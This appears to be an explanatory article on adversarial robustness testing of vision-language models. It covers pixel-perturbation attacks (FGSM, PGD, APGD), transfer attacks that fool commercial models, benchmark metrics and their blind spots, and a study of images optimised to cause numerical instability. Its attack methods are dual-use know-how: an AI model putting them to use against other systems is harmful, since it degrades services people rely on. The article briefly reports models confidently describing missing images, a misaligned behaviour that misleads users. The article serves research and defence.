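# Failures of Multimodal Models That Adversarial Perturbation Benchmarks Miss

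## How does a multimodal model read an image, and what does an adversarial benchmark test?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, audio or video. Researchers most often study vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about documents, and software agents use them to work from screenshots.

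To measure how robust a VLM is, researchers usually borrow a test from older work on image classifiers. They change an image's pixels very slightly, using optimisation to find a change that makes the model fail, and count how many answers stay correct. An image altered this way is an adversarial example, and a test built from such images is an adversarial perturbation benchmark. It tests severely for failures found by deliberate search, but models also fail without one, for example when a photograph is blurred or rotated, or when the model answers from the question and hardly uses the picture. *Induced Numerical Instability* (Wong, Sun and Sinha, March 2026) describes images that degrade a VLM by making its internal arithmetic unstable, and argues that adversarial perturbations do not capture this failure. Judging that claim requires knowing how a VLM gets from pixels to words and what the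 standard test optimises.

### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is still the usual subject of robustness experiments. It has the three parts that *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists for a typical model: a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector between them. Its encoder is CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its language model is Vicuna-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

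Suppose someone uploads a phone photo of a kitchen and types "What are the walls made of?" Software first pads the photo to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels, the size this encoder expects. A 12-megapixel photo loses about 99% of its pixels, so small print on a jar may be gone before any neural network runs. Each remaining pixel has a red, green and blue value, which makes 338,688 numbers in all.

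The encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 across and 24 down, and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates each patch's vector with information from the others, so a grey patch can end up encoded as part of a tiled wall. The connector, a small network also called the projection, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture as 576 extra "words" alongside the words of the question.

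The language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an image x, a prompt p and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x, p) = P(y₁ | x, p) · P(y₂ | y₁, x, p) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, p) · …

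Because each factor depends on the tokens before it, one wrong word early on can pull the rest of a caption after it.

Newer models vary the details, and many keep far more of the image's resolution, but the three-part layout is common. Its vision encoder is a weak point that attackers like to target. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, counted parameters in four open VLMs and found that the vision encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the total. The language model gets all its information about the image through this small part.

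### How an attack finds its perturbation

Every step from pixel to word probability is differentiable, so it is possible to compute a gradient, which measures how much a chosen output would change if a given pixel value increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters and make the right answer more likely. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients to change the pixels, making the right answer less likely.

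The standard formulation, which Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use for VLMs, starts from the task loss:

L(x, p, y) = −[log P(y₁ | x, p) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x, p) + …]

where y is now the correct answer. The loss is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, one number for each colour value of the image, that solves:

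maximise L(x + δ, p, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A cap on the largest single entry is an L∞ bound, which papers often write as "L∞ = 16/255". In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the output, such as "an ambulance" for a picture of a tank, and minimises the loss for that text.

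The simplest solution takes one step. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i. With every δᵢ capped at ε, the best choice is to push each value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

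The loss then rises by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|. In LLaVA-1.5 that sum has 338,688 terms. Each adds very little, but they all raise the loss, which largely explains why a faint change can do so much damage.

The linear approximation soon breaks down as the image moves away from x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient each time:

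xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)))

The clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keeps it within the legal brightness range. In PGD, the attacker must choose α, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, sets α automatically. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops improving enough, and resumes from the best image so far. Malik and colleagues ran it for 100 steps in their untargeted tests and 10,000 in their targeted ones.

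### What a budget of 16/255 allows

Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 16 levels, or 6.3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. Budgets of 8/255 (3.1%) and 4/255 (1.6%) are also common.

The cap limits how much each value can change but not how many values change, so attacks tend to change nearly every value by almost the full amount. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25.2 decibels for its images at 16/255, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 levels out of the 16 allowed. Papers routinely call such perturbations imperceptible, which is fair for a busy street scene, but noise of this strength can show as faint grain on a white wall or a clear sky.

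### White-box and transfer attacks

All the formulas above need the gradient, which requires access to the model's parameters. Attacks with this access are called white-box. Companies do not release the parameters of closed models, so outside attackers must use black-box methods, either sending the model many trial queries or using a transfer attack. A transfer attack optimises the image on open models, called surrogates, then submits it to the closed model in the hope that both share the weakness. Since the attacker cannot compute the closed model's task loss, transfer attacks usually optimise a different objective, such as making the image's encoding resemble that of another picture.

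*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest fall in between or mix the two. A failed white-box attack is some evidence of robustness, whereas a transfer attack may fail only because it used the wrong surrogates.

### How benchmarks keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of questions that the model still answers correctly after the attack. If a model gets 375 of 500 questions right on clean images and 100 right on attacked ones, its clean accuracy is 75% and its robust accuracy is 20%. Some papers instead report the difference, here 55 points, which can mislead when models have different clean accuracies. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two VLMs by their accuracy drop on 500 questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B started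 at 87.4% and Llama 3.2 Vision at 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports on the full dataset. Llama 3.2 Vision therefore could not lose more than 42.8 points, however fragile it was.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, but papers define "work" differently, and the definition can change the rate greatly. Zini and colleagues ran an attack on four open VLMs with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. When success meant that the model's description no longer matched the original picture, the rate was at least 93% on every model. When success meant that the description matched a picture the attacker chose, the rate was 41% on Granite-Vision and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Liu and Lao made the same distinction on 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer for a clean image and one for its attacked version at 16/255. The attack disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but only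 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message, so the two definitions gave rates that differed by a factor of nearly ninety.

Correctness itself also needs a definition, because people word answers differently. For short answers the field uses VQA accuracy (VQA stands for visual question answering), which comes from *VQA* (2015), the paper that set up the task. Ten people answer each question, and the model's answer scores

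min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

after software has put everything in lower case and removed punctuation and articles. The usual implementation, as in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results. An answer that two people gave then scores 0.6, an answer from three scores 0.9, and four are enough for full marks. The match has to be exact. If all ten people wrote "tile", then "ceramic" scores nothing.

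The metric for captions is CIDEr-D, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) introduced in *CIDEr* to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people wrote about the same image. It breaks the caption and each human reference into runs of one to four words. A run's weight rises with its frequency in the sentence and falls with the number of other images whose captions contain it, so "bald eagle" counts for much more than "of a". The score for each run length is the cosine similarity between the caption's weights and a reference's (1 for the same mix of phrases, 0 for no overlap), averaged over the references. The final score is the mean over the four run lengths. To prevent gaming, CIDEr-D gives no credit for repeating a phrase more often than the reference does, and it adds a length penalty that multiplies the score by about 0.61 when the caption is six words longer or shorter than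 the reference. The result is multiplied by 10, so the maximum score is 10.

In practice, good models get CIDEr-D scores a little above 1 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, though many papers multiply the score by 100. Wong and colleagues report 1.14 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean COCO images, and Malik and colleagues report 121.3 on a different sample, which is close to 1.14 once divided by 100. CIDEr-D rewards captions worded like the human reference captions, so an accurate but unusually worded caption will score badly.

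### Where the benchmarks stand

In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the first attacks on modern VLMs to 2023, when Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein extended white-box attacks to VLMs and another group fooled Google's Bard chatbot. In 2024, Xuanming Cui and colleagues concluded that attacks badly hurt captioning but only slightly hurt question answering.

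That last conclusion has not held up against stronger attacks. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with white-box access on 500 images from each of six datasets. Their plain attack runs APGD against a single correct answer. Their ensemble attack runs APGD against several acceptable answers, drops the images on which the model has already failed, and attacks the rest again with higher-precision arithmetic. The results below are for the model with its standard CLIP encoder.

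| Dataset and score | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr × 100) | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy, %) | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| TextVQA, reading text in images (accuracy, %) | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0 |

On VQAv2, the model kept 26.3% accuracy under the plain attack but fell to zero under the ensemble attack at the same budget. This is probably because an attack on one wording of the answer leaves the model free to give another acceptable wording. On TextVQA, accuracy rises slightly, from 6.2% to 6.5%, when the budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attack must have failed to find the worst images. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true worst-case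 accuracy, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

Most white-box work in 2026 still follows this pattern on the same models. *PDA* (April 2026) tests the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 with PGD as the standard white-box attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (July 2026) also runs 100 more steps of APGD on the images that survive a first round. Both papers are about defences, as is much of the study by Malik and colleagues, who get far better scores by swapping in encoders trained on adversarial examples. This practice makes papers easy to compare, but it provides little direct evidence about the models people now use.

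For closed models, the evidence comes from transfer attacks. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five commercial models with perturbations of at most 16/255 in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target images and altered each photograph over 300 small steps so that five open networks encoded it much like its target. They varied the exposure and colour balance during the optimisation so that the perturbation would not depend on the quirks of any one encoder. Then they asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph in at most 25 words. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o rated that description at least 0.5 for similarity to the commercial model's description of the target image.

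On average, 66.7% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 75.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it ranged from 55.7% to 61.4% across three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So a large commercial model can still mistake one picture for another because of noise optimised on different networks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes screenshots from the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in which all three describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Those few screenshots can't establish a success rate, but they show that the attacks can also work on the consumer products.

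A single attack success rate can mislead, because it depends on which attack and which images were used. In the results of Jia and colleagues, older attacks rarely succeed on these models. AnyAttack succeeded against GPT-5.4 0.5% of the time and the new attack 67.2%, so a benchmark built on AnyAttack would have made GPT-5.4 look almost perfectly robust. Across the six commercial models in the main comparison, the new attack averaged 75.0% on 1,000 image pairs and 85.5% on the 100 pairs used for side experiments. These rates also can't be converted into robust accuracy, because the test has no questions with known answers.

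*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports transferred attacks that alter an image and its caption together. The model must then judge whether the two match. The small GPT-5 models resisted these attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models, which suggests progress between model generations.

### Number formats

The ensemble attack of Malik and colleagues switches from half precision to single precision for the images that are hardest to attack. Half and single precision are formats for storing numbers in a computer, and the format matters for much more than the choice of attack.

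A computer stores a real number in a fixed number of bits. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the digits. The computer rounds any number that does not fit exactly to the nearest one that does, and the difference is the rounding error. For a number x in the format's normal range, the stored value is x(1 + k), where |k| never exceeds a limit that depends on the format.

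| Format | Bytes per number | Exponent bits | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (single precision) | 4 | 8 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.000006% |
| float16 (half precision) | 2 | 5 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 2 | 8 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.4% |

The shorter formats exist because models are large. Seven billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes in float32 and 14 in either 2-byte format, and graphics processors also process 2-byte numbers faster. Float16 keeps more digits than bfloat16 but cannot represent values above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers practically the same range as float32.

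Rounding error is relative, so its absolute size grows with the number. Float16 stores 2,048 exactly but rounds 2,049 to 2,048, while bfloat16 already rounds 257 to 256. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/256 apart, almost exactly one brightness level of an ordinary image. One rounding error is therefore much smaller than the 16 levels an attacker may add, but a VLM performs billions of operations for each word of its answer and rounds in nearly all of them.

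## Which failures can such a benchmark not see?

An adversarial perturbation benchmark changes the image and keeps everything else fixed, including the number format. A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines it as a way to measure the size of a change and the largest size allowed, such as "L∞, 16/255". This determines which images the attacker may submit, but a robust accuracy score also depends on assumptions that the threat model leaves out. The score depends on six assumptions in all, and a different kind of failure appears when each one is dropped.

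1. Someone optimises the input. Without an attacker, failures come from accidents, such as a page that somebody scanned sideways.
2. The goal is a wrong answer. Attackers often want something else. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 20 try to make the model wrong, 21 try to get past its safety rules and 14 try to take over its behaviour. An attacker can also optimise some quantity inside the model and let the answers suffer as a result.
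3. The change stays within a small pixel budget. A cap on each colour value is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that people barely notice a shift of one pixel, though by such measures it is a large change. On a page of black text, the shift turns some black pixels white, a jump of 255 levels where the usual budget allows 16. Creases, rotations and stickers fall outside the budget for the same reason.
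4. The correct answer stays the same. The budget is there to ensure this, since a change too small to see shouldn't alter what the picture shows. But a model can then score well simply by not reacting, and the test can't catch one that repeats its old answer after the picture has changed in a way that matters. The premise can also fail inside the budget. If a hairline crack is ten levels darker than the wall around it, an attack at 16/255 may erase it, and a model that then reports no crack is right but gets marked wrong.
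5. The computing setup stays fixed. A score comes from one type of processor, one number format and one batch size (the number of requests the computer handles together). Change any of these and some answers may flip.
6. Only the correctness of the answer counts. A model can be right by luck, or because the question gives the answer away, and the score is the same as if it had looked.

### Three meanings of "indirect"

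Indirect degradation is a loss of performance that results from something other than optimising for wrong answers. Wong and colleagues say that their images degrade a model "indirectly", but the word can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An image can be called non-adversarial because its maker optimised something other than wrong answers. This is easy to check by reading the loss function. But the standard is generous, since it would also cover transfer attacks on commercial models, which don't use the correct answer and are still commonly called adversarial.

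The damage may come from something like accumulated rounding error rather than from making one object look like another to the model. This mechanism is hard to establish because every attack changes the numbers inside the model. Establishing it takes an experiment, such as running the same image in a more precise number format to see whether the harm goes away.

It can also mean that there was no attacker, which is a fact about how the image was made and may not be apparent from the file itself.

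Wong and colleagues apply the word "indirectly" to their objective, then argue that the mechanism also differs. They can't mean that there is no attacker, because they compute each image with white-box gradients and say their goal is to degrade the model's performance.

### Six hard cases

The cases below all sit awkwardly with the standard test, for different reasons.

| Case | Premises it breaks | Sense in which it is indirect |
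|---|---|---|
| An image optimised to enlarge the model's internal values | Wrong answer as the goal | Objective; the mechanism is in dispute |
| A photograph optimised to look wrinkled | Pixel budget | None for the classifier under attack |
| An upside-down photograph | Optimiser, goal, pixel budget, sometimes the unchanged answer | No attacker |
| An upload that silently failed | Optimiser, goal, pixel budget, unchanged answer, scoring by correctness | No attacker |
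| The same file on another processor | Optimiser, goal, fixed setup | No attacker; mechanism |
| A sticker with a misleading word | Optimiser, pixel budget | No attacker, if the sticker is there by chance |

To increase rounding errors, Wong and colleagues look for an image change that makes the numbers inside the model large. They stay within 16/255, the correct answer doesn't change, and they measure ordinary accuracy and caption quality. Only the goal differs from the usual attack. Whether the resulting images count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. They qualify under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition, which includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. A definition based only on the loss function would exclude them.

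The wrinkled photograph is almost the reverse. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, simulate creases by computing a height map over the picture. The map is a sum of ripples at three scales, most of them of the form

a · sin(ωπd) · e^(−λd)

where d is the distance from a randomly placed centre, a sets the strength, ω the frequency and λ how quickly the ripple fades. The software moves each part of the picture in proportion to the slope of the map at that point, as if the surface had buckled, and then adjusts the brightness according to the height.

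A genetic algorithm picks the settings for each photograph. It keeps the best of eight candidates, recombines and mutates them, and stops after at most 350 trials. It needs no gradients, only the classifier's confidence in its answer. While the classifier is right, 70% of a candidate's score comes from lowering the confidence in the true label and 30% from resembling the original photograph. Once the classifier is wrong, candidates are ranked only by resemblance.

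Hu and colleagues tried this on 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories, with four CLIP-type models as classifiers. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 42–66%. They then gave the same wrinkled images to VLMs. LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, dropped from 68% to 45%, although nobody had optimised the images against LLaVA's answers.

The damage depended less on an attacker than the word "attack" in the paper's subtitle suggests. One version of the method, labelled "random", presumably skips the search and draws the wrinkle settings by chance. It still cut accuracy to between 52% and 75%, doing 72% to 83% as much damage as the full search. A crumpled poster might therefore cause similar errors by accident. However, Hu and colleagues simulated the wrinkles rather than photographing creased paper, and people would probably notice them. When asked to rate how natural the pictures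 looked, GPT-4o gave the clean ones 3.65 and the fully optimised ones between 2.29 and 2.72.

For classification, though, the search in the wrinkle study lowers the probability of the correct label, as an ordinary attack does. The only difference is that it has no pixel budget, so a benchmark that measured perturbation size differently could include it. Whether the harm to LLaVA is "indirect" is more debatable, but if it is, so is the harm from every transfer attack.

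Turning a photograph upside down requires no attacker or gradient, and it changes most pixels by far more than 16 levels. It can also change the correct answer to a question, such as what is above the table. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that a vertical flip did more harm on one dataset than nearly all of their severe corruptions. However, they score every altered image against the original answer, so a few of those errors may be correct descriptions of the flipped picture. They also report each model's largest drop across 133 alterations. Picking the worst of these is a very short search, so the absence of an attacker is partly a matter of degree.

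If an image upload fails without warning, the model receives a question about a picture but no picture, and it should say so. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found that they confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Even if the upload software lost the picture, the model is at fault for describing it anyway. Its guess can still be correct, so accuracy alone won't expose the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a harder variant, in which the model gets a genuine scan of the right kind that isn't the one the question is about. Training a model to decline eliminated invented answers to blank images, but some remained for these mismatched scans.

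A model can give different answers for the same image file on different processors, even though the pixel change is zero and therefore within any budget. Processors round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and processors that add in a different order get slightly different totals. When two candidate words are nearly tied, that difference can decide which one the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, saw both the answers and their length change this way in text-only models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) includes models that can read images, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, in similar tests. These changes may not count as degradation, because a flip can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and average accuracy may hardly move.

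*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people, of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models had to choose between the object and the word, such as (a) a clock or (b) a taxi. LLaVA-1.6-7B was right 97.5% of the time when the note was blank and 58.4% when it had the word on it. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, fell from 99.5% to 96.8%. The two-way choice probably makes the note more misleading, because the only wrong option is the word written on it.

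Somebody chose those words to mislead, but no algorithm optimised them, and a note saying "taxi" could end up beside a clock in any office. The model would make the same mistake whether the note was an attack or an accident. The difference matters a lot to a security team, because an attacker will put the note wherever it does the most harm.

### What threat models should cover

Researchers debated this problem before VLMs existed. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers followed the same unwritten rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it within a small budget, and wins if the classifier errs. They looked for real attackers who would follow those rules and could not find one who needed the change to be invisible. The usual example in these papers was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving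 car. But someone who wants to cause that crash can cover the sign or knock it down, and wind can also blow signs over.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which had survived every attack within its own perturbation budget. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also fooled the model, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

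The best reply to the 2018 critique is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Ian Goodfellow contributed to both papers. Carlini and colleagues agree that the small-budget threat model is "highly limited", but they defend it because a precise claim can be proved wrong, while a promise of robustness with no stated conditions can't be tested. Deliberate search also finds failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing it. A model that can't resist small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although resisting them doesn't imply resisting anything else.

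On this view, the benchmark is meant to measure only the worst case within a stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude errors in the data pipeline, such as the failed upload. They also say that breaking a defence with a change outside its stated limits is useful research but does not refute the claim made for the defence.

The defence is stronger than it first looks on two of the six premises, the need for an optimiser and the goal of a wrong answer. These premises limit only how people search for bad images, because a true worst-case score covers every image within the budget, no matter who made it or why. If a model really answered 40% of questions correctly on the worst possible images at 16/255, it would also answer those questions correctly on the images of Wong and colleagues, given the same computing setup and scoring rule. In practice the search is imperfect,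 so an image made with another goal can still reveal a failure that the benchmark missed. The other four premises are different, because even a perfect search would not cover a rotated photograph or a second processor.

The mistake is mostly in reading the score as a measure of general robustness. Researchers have at times encouraged this reading. Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary fails, this is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave due to "any" unforeseen randomness. That argument is fair for random noise within the perturbation budget, but it doesn't extend to a crease or a lost upload.

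Widening the threat model, however, makes robustness harder to measure. In *Position*, a paper published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine how security research mostly gave up fixed budgets for how much an attack may change the input when it moved from image classifiers to language models. They call resistance to small perturbations a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for robustness. They also note that the budget served as a stand-in for an unchanged picture, since a model that answers "dog" is correct if the attacker has replaced the cat with a dog. Without agreed limits, they argue, researchers struggle to say which attacks count, to judge whether one succeeded, and to compare two defences. Saxena and colleagues avoid much of this by testing every model on the same 133 alterations, chosen in advance, but a fixed list cannot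 reveal failures caused by alterations that nobody thought to include.

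## How can an image be built to make a model numerically unstable?

Wong and colleagues build their images with a label-free attack, which searches only for images that enlarge the numbers inside the VLM and never uses the correct answer. The images more than halved one model's caption scores but had no effect on some other combinations of model and task.

### Rounding error and functional sensitivity

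Wong and colleagues use "numerical instability" for two problems that can occur separately. One is rounding error, which they attribute to the implementation because it depends on the number format and software. The other is functional sensitivity, a property of the function itself, in which a small input change causes a large output change even with exact arithmetic.

Their example of functional sensitivity is a small network built on tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the network's input changes by d, its output is

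y = −2 tanh(4d)

For small z, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so a change of 0.01 gives an output of about −0.08, eight times as large. Exact arithmetic would give the same result, so the amplification does not come from rounding error. Sensitivity also depends on the starting point. Increasing d from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output by only about 0.005, because tanh has nearly levelled off. An attacker can therefore look for inputs where a network is sensitive.

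The two problems can also combine. Suppose the original input is 0.1. Float16 cannot store 0.1 exactly and uses about 0.099976 instead. The network then starts with d = −0.000024, although nobody has changed the input. The sensitive function makes this rounding error eight times bigger, so the network outputs about 0.0002 instead of zero.

Numerical analysts measure a computation's sensitivity to input changes separately from its rounding error. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition number for each part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This is the most that the part can magnify a small relative change to its input, assuming exact arithmetic. The paper then works out how much error rounding adds.

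*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in text-only models. The experiment made small changes to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model, running in float32. With a change of size 0.1, some directions affected the model's internal state much more than others, as the mathematics of the exact function predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, the direction hardly mattered, because rounding error was larger than the true effect of the change. Even smaller changes were usually lost in rounding and had no effect, but occasionally one moved a number to its next storable value and the output jumped.

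Those nudges changed word vectors, not pixels, so they don't show which problem dominates when an image changes. But the smallest change to an ordinary image file, one brightness level, is about 0.004 of the brightness range, or about 40 million times larger than 10⁻¹⁰.

### From rounding error to a usable objective

Ideally, the search would maximise the total rounding error over every operation in the model. If fᵢ is the exact result of operation i and f̂ᵢ is what the computer gets, the goal would be:

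maximise Σᵢ |f̂ᵢ − fᵢ|, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

Nobody can compute this sum, because the exact results may need infinitely many digits. A more precise format could stand in for exact arithmetic, but then every operation has to run twice. Rounding error also gives the search little guidance. As a pixel value rises smoothly, the error traces a very fine sawtooth, and the slope of one tooth doesn't show where the large errors are.

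Wong and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the error of a single operation. Let e be the number format's largest relative rounding error.

The input x may be off by up to e·|x| before the operation even begins. Let L be the operation's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the operation can multiply any change in its input. The input's rounding error can then grow to at most L·e·|x|. The computer also has to round the result f(x), which adds up to about e·|f(x)|. Together, leaving out a negligible product of two rounding errors:

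error ≤ L·e·|x| + e·|f(x)|

If an operation multiplies its input by 8 in float16, where e is about 0.0005, the error bound is about 0.008 for an input of 1 and about 0.8 for an input of 100. The bound grows a hundredfold with the input, but in both cases it is 0.1% of the result.

The number format fixes e, and the Lipschitz constant L is impractical to use because even estimating it for a whole network is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. That leaves |x| and |f(x)|, the magnitudes of each operation's inputs and outputs, which depend on the image. The substitute objective is to make these intermediate values as large as possible. A single run of the model produces them, and the search can compute their gradient with respect to the pixels in the usual way.

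Large values can cause errors because computers round the results of addition. Float16 stores 2,049 as 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 changes nothing. If a later step subtracts 2,048, the result is 0 instead of 1, and a relative error of 0.05% has become an error of 100%. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token. For a simple running sum of n numbers, Budzinskiy and colleagues give a worst-case error of about (n − 1)·e times the sum of the numbers' absolute sizes, where e is the largest relative error from rounding once. With 4,096 numbers in float16, (n − 1)·e is about 2, so the possible error is larger than the sum itself. To limit this error, engineers usually keep running totals in a more precise format.

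Raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily raise the error itself. To check that it did, Wong and colleagues ran the model in both float16 and float32 and added up the absolute differences between the two runs over all operations. On COCO images with Idefics3-8B, the total rose as the search went on, and a similar measurement trended upward for all four models they tested. This confirms that the images increase absolute rounding error, but not that rounding error caused the wrong answers, and the damage was about as large when they ran the finished images in float32.

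### How the search runs

The search starts from one image and one prompt. Like PGD, it updates the image using the signs of the gradients and stays within the perturbation budget, but it computes the gradients from the substitute objective instead of the task loss.

Using only the gradient's sign helps here because the objective sums values that can differ enormously in size, and so can their gradients. If the steps were proportional to the gradient, a few pixels with huge gradients could account for nearly all of the change to the image. With sign updates, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient.

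Wong and colleagues also store a separate copy of the perturbation in float64, an 8-byte format with a relative rounding error of at most 2⁻⁵³. The model runs in a much shorter format, and storing the perturbation that way too would expose the search to the errors it is meant to cause. Just below 1, neighbouring float16 values are about 0.0005 apart, so an update smaller than half of that could be lost. In float64, small updates add up correctly over many steps, and the computer rounds the result to the model's format only when the altered image enters the model.

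### What happened to four models

Wong and colleagues tested four open VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hugging Face's Idefics3-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-1B. They took 500 images each from COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of captioned photographs, and asked for a short caption. For question answering, they took 500 images each from TextVQA and VQAv2 and asked for answers in as few words as possible. They also used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The abstract lists MMVet too, but the paper gives no results for it.

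Each search ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), and the scores are averages over three runs. The three controls were the clean image, the image with uniform random noise within the budget, and the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, clipped to the budget. The Gaussian control is fairly severe because clipping leaves about half of the noise values at the limit. None of the controls was an ordinary adversarial attack such as PGD.

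The table gives the score on clean images and then on the optimised ones. The first two rows are CIDEr-D scores and the others are accuracies.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics3-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B | Janus-Pro-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.14 → 0.845 | 0.664 → 0.273 | 0.975 → 0.826 | 0.466 → 0.454 |
| Flickr30k | 0.869 → 0.639 | 0.557 → 0.221 | 0.759 → 0.697 | 0.415 → 0.412 |
| TextVQA | 0.446 → 0.337 | 0.593 → 0.327 | 0.456 → 0.387 | 0.485 → 0.361 |
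| VQAv2 | 0.747 → 0.746 | 0.783 → 0.560 | 0.701 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.612 |
| POPE | 0.840 → 0.840 | 0.840 → 0.723 | 0.794 → 0.774 | 0.866 → 0.818 |

Idefics3 had by far the largest drops, losing 59% of its caption score on COCO, 60% on Flickr30k and 45% of its accuracy on TextVQA. Random noise never lowered any model's score by more than 7% on any dataset, so the search clearly found a weakness that noise of similar strength does not.

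The average fall across the 20 combinations is 18%, although the paper's text puts it at about 13%. Idefics3 accounts for more than half of the total fall, and the average for the other three models is 10%. The paper's headline claim of significant degradation therefore depends heavily on one model.

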